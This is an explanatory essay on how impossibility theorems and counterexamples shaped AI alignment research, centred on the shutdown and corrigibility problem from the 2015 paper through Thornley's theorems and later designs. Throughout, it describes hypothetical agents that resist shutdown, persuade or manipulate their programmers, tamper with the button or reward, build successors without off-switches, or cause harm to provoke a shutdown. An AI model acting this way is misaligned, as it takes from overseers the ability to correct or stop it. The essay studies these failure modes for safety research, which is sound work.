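# How negative results and impossibility theorems have shaped AI alignment research

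## What negative results are and how to tell whether one ended a line of research

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their designers or users intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the concern in 1960, before the field existed, when he warned that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Researchers still disagree about what a system should be faithful to. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in distinguishing instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as separate targets. He also cites work in which progress on one notion of alignment made another worse.

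A good part of the alignment literature consists of negative results, which are proofs, counterexamples or experiments showing that an approach fails or cannot do what people hoped. Whether a negative result ended a line of research depends on what it ruled out and on what researchers did next. Both are easy to get wrong, and readers may too quickly assume that the better-known results made the field give up.

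### Agents, scores and agendas

An agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a delivery robot. Much of the theory concerns one idealised agent, the expected utility maximiser. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the maximiser picks the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o that action a might bring about.

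Suppose a delivery robot's designer scores an on-time parcel at 10, a late one at 4 and a broken one at 0. The motorway gives an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of breakage, for an average of 8. The side streets give an equal chance of arriving on time or late, for an average of 7, so the robot takes the motorway. If the designer lowers the score for breakage to −20, the motorway's average drops to 4 and the robot takes the side streets. Anything the designer leaves out of the scores, such as children playing in the side streets, doesn't affect the choice.

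Theorists like the expected utility maximiser as a model because it is precise enough to prove theorems about. Nobody writes down a utility function for today's language models, so these theorems apply to them only if they behave enough like expected utility maximisers.

A reward function also assigns scores, but it is used in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. The function scores states or actions during training, but the trained program may still pursue something other than what the function rewards. Großmann describes models that act competently in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

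A research agenda is a person's or group's stated programme of work, with a goal and a preferred approach. The goal gives the work its direction, for instance "build a capable system that lets people switch it off". Before anyone can prove a theorem about that goal, a researcher has to decide what counts as a system, what information it has about the switch, and what "lets" means. These definitions and assumptions make up a formulation, which is one precise way of stating the problem. A direction can have many formulations, and a proof applies to one of them, or at best to a family of them.

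The philosophers of physics Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023) make nearly the same distinction in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, where they separate a modeller's general purpose from the technical goal that a theorem rules out. In one of their examples, from the mid-1990s, the US Forest Service needed a plan for using part of the Shoshone National Forest, and an oil company, local industries and government bodies all had to be able to accept it. One way to get such a plan would have been a voting rule that met the conditions of Arrow's theorem, the most famous impossibility result in voting theory, but the theorem proves that no such rule exists. The planners went ahead with public participation anyway. They needed a procedure that the parties saw as fair and transparent, which is a looser requirement. Cuffaro makes a similar point about quantum physics, where certain striking theorems lose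 their force when the question is what people can actually build.

### Impossibility theorems

An impossibility theorem proves that no object can satisfy all the conditions on a given list at once. It doesn't rule out an object that satisfies only some of them.

Three flatmates want a washing-up rota that assigns exactly one person to each evening, repeats every week, and gives everyone an equal share in the long run. No such rota exists, because seven evenings cannot be divided equally among three people. The flatmates can still share the washing-up fairly if they relax one condition. They can drop the one-person condition on Sundays and all wash up together, which leaves two evenings each. They can let the order run on from one week into the next, so that each person does seven evenings every three weeks. Or they can accept that one person does three evenings a week while the others do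 two.

An impossibility theorem proves that a set of conditions cannot all hold together, so at least one must be given up. The proof does not show which, so the theorem can be read as a list of conditions to consider giving up. Freeborn and colleagues compare the conditions to the dials of a combination lock and say the theorem shows only that the chosen combination does not open it.

The flatmates also assumed, without writing it down, that there are dishes every evening. If they eat out on Fridays, six evenings remain and all three written conditions hold. Physicists call impossibility results no-go theorems. The entry *no-go theorem* in nLab, an online reference work on mathematics and physics, notes that they often serve to bring out loopholes. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, sorts these loopholes into five places: the goal itself, the stated physical assumptions, background assumptions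 from established theory, the framework in which someone posed the question, and the mathematical structures that represent it. He thinks researchers neglect the mathematics most, although they usually have the least independent evidence for it. He also notes that a proof against a demanding goal does not carry over to a weaker one. For example, a proof that no method can certify every system as safe leaves open a method that certifies many of them.

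Computer science has a clear example of a theorem that people use this way. Any method that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case. Counting sort avoids this limit because it doesn't compare items, and Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, cites the bound as a guide to when a programmer should switch to such a method. Guo would reserve the term "design specification" for impossibility results that come with a boundary one can compute in advance, a measured penalty for crossing it, and a rule for what to do instead. These conditions are demanding, and a theorem can matter a great deal without meeting them.

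A theorem can end a line of research, or nearly end it, when no one is willing to give up any of its assumptions. Freeborn and colleagues contrast their own cases with Bell's theorem. Physicists generally agree that it undercuts the search for a theory in which hidden local facts settle the outcomes of quantum measurements, largely because they refuse to give up its assumptions.

Authors can also claim far more than this. The preprint *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (July 2025), for example, lists whole families of alignment proposals as eliminated, including debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. It links its theorem to debate by stating that debate "requires universal approximation", roughly the capacity to imitate any function. This is a further premise, which a defender of debate can deny. Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable,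 so he has no reason to play down impossibility theorems, yet he is more careful about them. Proofs that verifying alignment is computationally intractable, he writes, concern the worst case and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### Counterexamples and failed experiments

A counterexample describes a case in which a proposed method would fail. If one flatmate suggests that whoever finishes eating first should wash up, another could object that the slowest eater would never have to. The objection shows that this rule is unfair, but it has no bearing on any other rota.

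How much a counterexample should count against a method depends on what the method was meant to achieve. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sets a very high standard. He alternates between proposing a plausible training method and looking for a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. In *My research methodology*, he allows simple or extreme toy cases, since a good method should work even there. He put the chance of finding a strategy that withstands such counterexamples at 25–50%, and expected a failed search to turn up "hard cases", simple situations in which severe misalignment seems unavoidable. A researcher who only wants a method that works on next year's systems can dismiss the same toy case. A long run of counterexamples may lead people to suspect an impossibility theorem, but it doesn't prove one, even if the method fails at the same point every time.

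In a failed experiment, researchers build or train something and it does not do what they hoped. This is the least general kind of negative result. It applies only to the models, data and amount of effort involved, and the cause may be a bug or a model too small for the task. But experiments can answer questions about the world that proofs can't, such as how often human judges fall for a bad argument.

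Two results that Großmann cites show what proofs and experiments can each contribute. Both concern a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that optimising a proxy can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold. Their theorem is the place to look for conditions that would keep a proxy safe. Gao and colleagues found experimentally in 2023 that stronger optimisation first raised and then lowered performance on their reference measure, which is evidence that the problem occurs in practice, at least in the systems they tested.

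### Four tests for an abandoned agenda

Whether a result caused researchers to abandon an agenda is a historical question, and knowing the mathematics does not answer it. The claim holds up only if four things are true:

1. The work stopped after the result appeared.
2. The researchers gave the result as their reason.
3. Rival causes (money, people leaving, the arrival of large language models) do not explain the stop better.
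4. The researchers dropped the question itself and did not restate it.

Dardashti recounts an episode from particle physics that shows why one needs all of them. In the 1960s physicists hoped to merge the symmetries of space and time with the "internal" symmetries that relate different kinds of particle. A series of no-go theorems between 1964 and 1967 ended with one by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula, and most discussion then stopped. Hardly anyone tried to weaken the stated conditions. Between 1971 and 1974 three separate groups merged the two kinds of symmetry by using a more general algebra than the one Coleman and Mandula took for granted. Physicists now call the result supersymmetry. None of the groups had set out to get around the theorem, and none of their first papers mentioned it.

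Showing that work stopped requires a dated record of the papers, talks, code and job advertisements that the people behind the agenda produced before and after the result. The decline has to begin after the result, allowing for papers already in progress. Discover's *Valuing Negativity*, a magazine essay on physics, describes theorists who take the strongest no-go theorems as personal challenges, so a negative result can also bring more people in. Sometimes one group stops while another continues the work under a different name.

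The best evidence of why a line of research ended is a statement by the people who did the work, written close to the time and naming the result. Even that is only partial evidence, because researchers choose which reasons to mention, and a theorem is a more respectable reason than a lost grant or boredom. Researchers seldom publish an account of why they let a project lapse, so the lack of a statement is weak evidence either way. An outsider's claim that a result ended the research is even weaker evidence.

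A sincere statement can also rest on a misreading. In 1932 John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that no hidden variables could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that the proof assumed its own conclusion. Two physicists who did not know of her objection still called the proof "rather decisive" in 1963, and John Bell did not make his influential argument that it failed to support von Neumann's conclusion until 1966. Philosophers still argue over what von Neumann meant to claim. The 1963 statement is good evidence of what the two physicists believed, but it does not show that they were right.

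To rule out other causes for a decline in research, a historian needs budgets, staff lists and dates. The most helpful evidence is a comparison with a neighbouring agenda that had the same funders and similar staff but no negative result. If that agenda faded in the same year, the theorem probably had little to do with the decline. In alignment, the main alternative cause to check is the rise of large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text. They gave researchers something to experiment on, and that could draw people away from theoretical work on idealised agents whether or not a theorem had blocked that work. In the physics case, one reason for merging the symmetries had been to explain why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass, and that reason became less important once physicists understood that both particles are made of quarks. Dardashti does not attribute the lull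 to this, but a historian would have to rule it out.

Finally, checking whether a line of research ended requires reading the content of later papers, since titles and vocabulary change. If a researcher publishes a design that keeps the original aim but drops one of the theorem's conditions, the theorem ended only one formulation of the question. The symmetry case is harder to classify, because work on the question did stop for a few years before people studying something else answered it.

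Even if an agenda passes all four tests, ending it may have been a mistake. Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first "unreliable tools in stopping research programmes", though he draws his cases from physics and relies heavily on theorems that researchers later found ways around. Alignment researchers have one freedom that physicists lack, because they design the systems their theorems describe and can often change the conditions a theorem assumes. But they cannot redesign people, so if a proof assumes a human judge who is unable to check every step of a long argument, redesigning the machine will not make that assumption false.

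The alignment results that raise these questions, in order of date:

- 2013: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe the Löbian obstacle to agents that trust their successors.
- 2015: Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong publish *Corrigibility*, on off-switch designs that fail.
- 2018: Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show that behaviour alone does not separate a person's values from their mistakes.
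- 2020: Beth Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate.
- January 2021: Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is an undecidable problem, one that no program can settle in every case.
- December 2021: Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu publish counterexamples to methods for making a model report what it knows.
- 2024: Elliott Thornley publishes theorems on the difficulty of designing agents that shut down on command.
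- 2026: *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) adds an impossibility theorem about gatekeeping AI agents.

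## The 2015 corrigibility paper and its failed off-switch designs

An expected utility maximiser has a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody programmed it to value survival. A machine whose utility function counts paperclips makes no more of them once it is off, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher than an otherwise equal plan that lets people stop it. It has the same reason to resist a change to its goal. If the programmers made it count staples instead, there would be fewer paperclips, which counts against the change even if the machine knows the programmers wanted staples all along.

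Corrigibility is the disposition to cooperate with such corrections. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015), which they presented at a workshop in Austin, Texas. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

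"Corrigibility" first rejects two simple ways to make an agent accept shutdown. One is to add penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. The agent would still have an incentive to deceive them, so it would look for forms of deception that the penalties didn't cover. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has to learn from people. But an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, as they report it, might study which drugs satisfy people most, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from handing them out. The paper's aim was to design an agent that never had an incentive to resist.

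### The model

"Corrigibility" studies only shutdown, to keep the question small enough for proofs, and does not propose the resulting button for real machines. The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal one is their first, possibly flawed attempt to specify what they want, and the shutdown one rewards stopping safely. The paper concedes that it is unrealistic to assume anyone could write the second. For example, a machine told to stop halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by dropping everything at once, or it might spend days taking the building down.

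The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The task is to combine the two functions into one that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down after a press.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues the normal goal.

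The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to score outcomes by the normal function if nobody presses the shutdown button and by the shutdown function if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent's expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it can lower the chance of a press to 0.1 by persuading the programmers not to press the button, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. It would do this even if the persuasion took so long that normal operation was worth only 9, because its expected score would still be 8.5.

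Raising the score for shutdown gives the agent a reason to cause a button press instead of preventing one. If shutdown scores 15, the agent expects 12.5 if it leaves the button alone and 14.5 if it raises the chance of a press to 0.9. An agent that cannot reach the button might then do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers press it. The paper's first two theorems show more generally that the agent will use a given costly way of preventing a press if the shutdown score is low enough, and a given costly way of causing one if the score is high enough.

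### Armstrong's correcting term

In the example, the two branches balance if shutdown also scores 10. But the programmers don't know in advance how well the agent's work will go, and any change in its prospects upsets the balance. If the agent wins the lottery, for example, it has more to lose from a button press.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed a way to keep the two sides level. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to spend effort on seizing the detonator. His method adds a correcting term to the utility of one outcome so that it always matches the other. The 2015 paper uses a variant, in which the agent's utility after a press is

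shutdown utility + f(a), where f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a].

Here a is the agent's first action, E is the average, and the vertical bar means "given that". With the numbers above, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so shutdown now scores 4 + 6 = 10. Leaving the button alone gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, and persuading the programmers gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10. If persuading them lowers the value of normal work to 9, f falls to 5 and the plan is worth 9, so the agent doesn't try it.

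The agent also obeys the button. The correcting term depends only on the agent's first action, so after the button is pressed, the agent can raise its score only by shutting down well.

### Two ways the corrected design fails

Both failures come from how the correcting term is computed. For any first action, the term sets the value of the outcome where the button is pressed equal to the value the agent expects if it is not pressed. The agent therefore chooses its first action as if it were certain that the button will not be pressed.

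Suppose the agent is about to write software for heavy machinery. It can do a little extra work to make the machines halt when someone presses the button, or it can leave that feature out, in which case a press would be a disaster by the shutdown function's standard.

| First action | Normal utility if no press | Shutdown utility if press | Correcting term | Total if press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
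| Machines that halt | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines that ignore the button | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent leaves the feature out because doing so saves 0.1, and the compensation term grows to offset any disaster that results. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the saving and however great the damage. The design completely fails the fourth condition, since the agent will not give up any utility to keep shutdown working in the things it builds, or in itself when it rewrites its own code.

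In the second failure, the agent manages the news by arranging for the button to be pressed when events go against its normal goal. Suppose a coin is about to fall, and the normal goal is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent would expect 10 without a press. The correcting term makes a press worth the same amount, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads.

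Although this looks harmless with a coin, an agent that reasons this way would take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever one failed. If its programmers tended to shut it down after news it considered very good, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

Armstrong's 2010 version is less exposed to this problem because, unlike the 2015 model, it assumes that the AI cannot influence the event that triggers the explosives. He wanted that event to be something like a quantum measurement, and he computed the correction separately for each history leading up to it. A press after tails would then be worth only what tails is worth, so the arm would gain the agent nothing. But building the arm makes "tails and no press" impossible, so the formula averages over cases that never occur and divides zero by zero. Armstrong had warned of such a breakdown, and also that "great care" would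 be needed with a self-improving AI.

### What the paper proved and what it left open

The last four of the paper's six theorems apply only to the utility function with the correcting term above. They do not cover every way of combining two utility functions or every way of building an agent. The authors conjectured that no simple combination of this form can meet their conditions, writing only that this "seems possible". They thought counterfactual reasoning might solve the news problem, but expected the successor problem to be harder because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

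Soares and his co-authors also doubted their own list of conditions. The fourth requires the agent to make an effort to keep its successors open to shutdown, and the fifth requires it to pursue its normal goal otherwise, but the paper doesn't specify how much effort is enough. An agent that put preserving its off switch above everything else might use all its resources to check the switch. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation and called the problem "wide-open".

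The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether the result could be generalized to every combined utility function. Fallenstein answered that the question was either trivial or underspecified. If "pursue the normal goal until a press" has the same meaning as in the paper, it determines the agent's choices in every situation, so any other function that meets the demand produces the same choices, with the same bad consequences. If the phrase means something else, someone must first define it, and a theorem can't establish which definition is acceptable. The paper ruled out one formulation, and Fallenstein's answer extends this only to other functions that fit the same formulation.

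At the same conference, Armstrong (2015) reported a positive result in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. The paper describes an "indifferent" agent that neither blocks nor encourages changes to its values, at least for the changes it has been programmed to accept. He says this solves the problem he had posed, which was to prevent the agent from manipulating the change. That is a narrower requirement than the five conditions.

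### How it came to be retold as an impossibility result

The stronger reading had appeared by March 2015, when Fallenstein called the paper an "impossibility result", though in a title that ended with a question mark. Later accounts dropped the doubt. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* says that the desired behaviour is generally hard to get "out of any expected utility maximizer" and cites MIRI's examples. The examples suggest this, but the 2015 paper doesn't prove it.

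MIRI's own retelling is more careful in a footnote than in its main text. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents a dialogue in which a computer scientist keeps proposing repairs. The last proposal is a placeholder for "some other clever idea", and the reply is that this idea amounts to having the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. The footnote concedes that the authors have seen this flaw in some of the ideas people proposed. A reader who skips it could easily conclude that every repair must fail in this way.

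The failed attempts also became evidence for a much broader claim. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post by someone who worked on the companion site, recalls a sentence from an earlier draft that gave the technical intuitions gained from this work as the real reason for MIRI's "particularly strong confidence" that the problem is hard. Several commenters objected that the work had assumed too much. Jan Kulveit argued that if a toy model assumes expected utility maximisation, the problem becomes "something between hard to reason about and unsolvable". A defender replied that the theory is still the best available model of a rational agent, and that one doesn't discard Newton's theory of gravity because it has gaps. Another commenter answered that physicists know where Newton's theory fails, whereas people, animals and language models depart from utility maximisation all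 the time and nobody has a rule for when. I find this last point the best argument against *strong* confidence, though it doesn't show that the problem is easy.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) and *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* later presented theorems about whole classes of agents, but these theorems rest on their own premises and do not support the 2015 paper.

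### Holtman's objection and his constructions

The most persistent critic of the stronger reading is Koen Holtman, a researcher in Eindhoven. When someone in an online discussion asked him about MIRI's "supposed impossibility results", adding "I think these exist?", he answered that there were none. He wrote that the 2015 paper shows that one approach did not work and "does not prove anything for other approaches". He blamed the misunderstanding on retellings that grow more extreme as they spread.

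He argues that the design failed because it used a conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual. In the coin example, conditioning on an unpressed button leaves only the cases in which nobody pressed it, and with the arm in place these are all heads. With a counterfactual, the agent instead imagines that something holds the button unpressed and leaves everything else alone. The coin would still land tails half the time, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm and has no reason to build it.

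This removes the incentive to manage the news. It does not by itself give the agent a reason to build machines that halt, because an agent that plans as if the button will never be pressed has no use for such machines. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, therefore modelled agents that can reason about preserving their own utility function. He took five of his six formal conditions from the 2015 paper and proved that a "safety layer" meets all six in what he calls a large set of non-hostile universes. He offers no guarantee for a universe in which an unstoppable process damages the agent. A 2020 paper specified Armstrong's indifference method in enough detail to implement, and a 2021 paper produced equivalent agents more simply, by having them plan as if they lived in a specified counterfactual world.

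Yudkowsky, who had not yet looked at the 2019 paper, said he would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claims. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who had read about six pages, objected that the proofs assume one can point to the event "someone pressed the button" inside the agent's model of the world. If the agent receives only a 0 or a 1, it is unclear how to make it care about people pressing the button as opposed to a rock falling on it. Another critic expected such methods to yield only agents too weak to do anything new and impressive, since finding new solutions takes the kind of goal-directed search that makes shutdown a problem.

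Holtman replied that engineers routinely build systems that recognise a stop signal, and that he had promised a lower risk, not a perfect guarantee. He advised against building an AI that rebuilds its reasoning from the ground up. His constructions are good evidence against the claim that the 2015 conditions are jointly impossible under every formalisation. They don't show that anyone could give a trained, highly capable system the properties he proved. The critics mostly doubt this second point, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

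### Work on the problem after 2015

Research continued after the paper appeared. By late March 2015, an online research forum held more than a dozen posts on corrigibility, indifference and related ideas, most of them by Armstrong. *Utility indifference*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material, describes several later attempts and calls the subject an "area of actively continuing research". In one design, the agent treats the probability that the button is pressed as fixed at 25%, whatever the real probability is. If an asteroid is approaching, the agent would commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then reason as if this had lowered the chance of impact to 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a counterfactual of the kind Holtman later recommended. The entry reports only a suspicion that their agent might misbehave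 because it ignores real connections between the button and the rest of the world.

The same entry describes a misreading in the opposite direction. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had shown that certain learning programs do not learn to avoid interruptions, and journalists reported this as a general solution to the off-switch problem. One of these programs always assumes that it will take the best available action next, so it never learns to expect an interruption. A system that understood its situation would learn to expect one.

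Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined a related setting, in which agents learn what people value and so treat a shutdown command as useful information. He found that a programmer's error in the reward function can remove the agents' incentive to obey, and compared this with the difficulties in the 2015 paper. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by paraphrasing the five conditions.

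It is harder to establish how much of this work MIRI did. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, the companion page, says that MIRI ran "some workshops" with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody came up with a really good idea. It gives no dates, attendance or staff numbers. It also says that there is more to explore, that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory, and that grantmakers and journal editors had trouble seeing what the problem was. None of this describes researchers stopping because of a theorem. MIRI also later changed course as an organisation, which would make it harder to infer a motive from a gap in its output.

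A decade later, the researcher Max Harms was working on corrigibility at MIRI. He proposes making it an AI's only goal. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, Harms had set out the theory and was looking for collaborators because essentially nobody had tested it. There were no benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers.

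## Later shutdown theorems and the designs that give up one premise

Fallenstein had told Tegmark that a general version of the 2015 result would first need a definition of the goal. Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gave one in 2024. His version of the shutdown problem keeps the 2015 demands that the agent shut down when the button is pressed, leave the button alone and otherwise work competently, but drops the demand about successors.

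His three theorems apply to any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, so an agent that can be trusted to leave the button alone must break at least one of them. For each condition, he asks whether engineers could train a useful agent to break it and whether breaking it would help keep the agent under control. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

### Preference, completeness and patience

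The agent chooses once among three options. It can leave the shutdown button alone, in which case it expects a press with a probability of, say, 50%. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to 10%, or try to cause one, which raises it to 90%. A press shuts the agent down immediately. The agent's choice affects only the probability of a press.

Thornley's first theorem is that an agent that prefers to carry on will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers shutdown will reliably try to cause it. The proof treats each option as a lottery over the same two outcomes. This works if the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button. If it also prefers a higher chance of the better outcome, an agent that wants to carry on must choose the option with the 10% chance of a press. Three further conditions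 keep its comparisons consistent:

- Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It doesn't care about shifts of probability between outcomes it is indifferent between.

This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows that such an agent is hard to get if its preferences are complete, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A person who is exactly indifferent between two £10 notes will prefer one if a penny is added to it. But someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician would still be torn if doctors earned an extra £10 a year. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

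Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer when comparing trajectories (courses of events) of the same length. Take short trajectories with 0 to 5 facts and long ones with 0 to 5 facts, which form 36 short-long pairs. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short trajectory and two in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a short trajectory to two in a long one. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30, it has a reason to tamper with the button. Thornley calls the example "unduly precise", since a useful agent need only generally prefer more facts, but a looser pattern still produces many such preferences.

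The results so far assume that tampering takes none of the agent's time or energy. In practice it takes some of both, which the agent could have used to pursue its goal, but the last theorem shows why this may not deter it. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which requires very little patience, and that an idle step before shutdown makes no difference to it. It then prefers finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 at the first and shutting down before the second, so it would give up 50 facts to postpone the shutdown.

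The general proof again relies on completeness, which means that at any step the agent prefers carrying on, prefers shutting down, or is indifferent. If it prefers carrying on, then a sacrifice it would make now for a larger gain later is also one it would make to avoid shutdown. If it prefers shutting down, then by the same reasoning it would give something up now to have the button pressed. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. These are preferences between courses of events, and the agent can act on them only if it finds a way to influence the button without giving up more than it is willing to. Thornley therefore writes that the theorem "suggests" the agent will tamper with the button.

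The most natural condition to break is the agent's indifference to tampering, since trainers could punish tampering. Thornley shares the 2015 paper's worry that the agent could still interfere in ways the penalties didn't cover, such as using a decoy button. He adds that even a general aversion to tampering might be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. His argument relies on the fact that nobody currently understands trained systems well enough to tell how general or strong such an aversion is, so better methods for inspecting models would weaken it.

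### A conflict between indifference and sensible betting

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* finds a conflict between two conditions that seem harmless. Under "weak indifference", an agent prefers action A to action B if A has the higher expected utility both when the shutdown button is pressed and when it is not. An agent that breaks this condition would accept lower expected utility in both cases to change the chance of a press. Under "sane pure bets", if two actions give the same chance of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

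The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland. The agent should be indifferent to who wins, but may bet on the result by sending a courier to either country. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so the country he visits has a 10% chance of winning. A winning bet pays 1, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
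|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, an agent that satisfies sane betting prefers a bet on Southland. Sending that bet to Southland instead saves the fee whoever wins, so by weak indifference the agent prefers to send it there. But once the courier is going to Southland, by sane betting the agent prefers a bet on Northland, and by weak indifference it prefers to send that bet to Northland. This returns the agent to the first row, so its preferences are circular. The same construction works for any utility function that gives at least two outcomes different scores.

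This explains another fault in the 2015 design with the correcting term. Because the design satisfies the indifference condition, it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely the press is. The paper that gives the proof recommends looking for agents that break one condition in limited and predictable ways, rather than concluding that the shutdown problem is unsolvable.

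One reader argued that sane betting is the condition to give up. In the reader's example, an AI wants to raise human intelligence and can either run careful studies or release a virus that raises it sooner and also makes people love the AI. Both plans can have almost no chance of leading to the button being pressed, the virus because it removes people's wish to press it. Sane betting then requires the AI to release the virus. This objection is strong because it shows that the condition conflicts with the purpose of the button even without indifference.

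### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley himself proposes dropping completeness. He wants agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories, a condition he abbreviates as POST. Such an agent prefers five facts to four when shutdown comes at the same time in both cases, but it has a preferential gap in all 36 of the pairs above. It gains nothing by shifting probability from short trajectories to long ones.

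Trainers can't observe a preferential gap directly, so they look for an agent that chooses at random between lengths. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to do this. The agents move around a small grid and collect coins, and can step on a button that makes the game longer. The researchers' reward function, DReST, discounts the reward for lengths that the agent keeps choosing, so that it does best by varying them. They measured two things:

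Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(length) × (expected coins at that length ÷ most coins obtainable at that length)

When a game can have two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1 on neutrality, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. An agent is fully useful if it collects as many coins as it can in a game of either length. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures. This shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the behaviour in a grid, but not whether a system that understood what the button was for would keep choosing at random.

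Thorstad objects to the usefulness measure. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game two. A standard agent extends the game and gets two coins. A neutral agent averages 1.5 but still scores as fully useful, because the measure compares it only with other agents in games of the same length. If the long game offered 99 coins, the neutral agent would average 50. Thorstad calls this lost performance a safety tax, and it has no upper limit. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he evades tax, whether or not he goes to jail, and ignores that evasion makes jail more likely.

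Cullen and her colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday idea of usefulness. Part of the loss is intended, since an agent that postpones its own shutdown to collect more coins is doing what the design is meant to prevent. The objection is stronger when running longer doesn't involve evading people. A robot that stops for repairs so it can work another year is behaving well, and its owner wouldn't want it to be neutral about that.

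### Ranked rewards

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins with a no-go result of its own and then gives up the premise that an agent maximises a single stream of reward. The result covers environments with three features: an off action, after which the reward is zero forever; a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward; and catastrophic states, which people consider bad but the reward function scores as positive.

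The proof takes each feature in turn. The off action earns zero reward, so an agent that expects any positive reward from continuing avoids it. If genuine rewards are at most 1 per step and each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, they total at most 10, while tampering that yields 2.1 per step totals 21, so the agent prefers to tamper. If the agent can reach a rich resource only by going through a catastrophe, the plan with the highest reward goes through it. Therefore, no single reward function can meet the five 2015 conditions in every environment of this kind.

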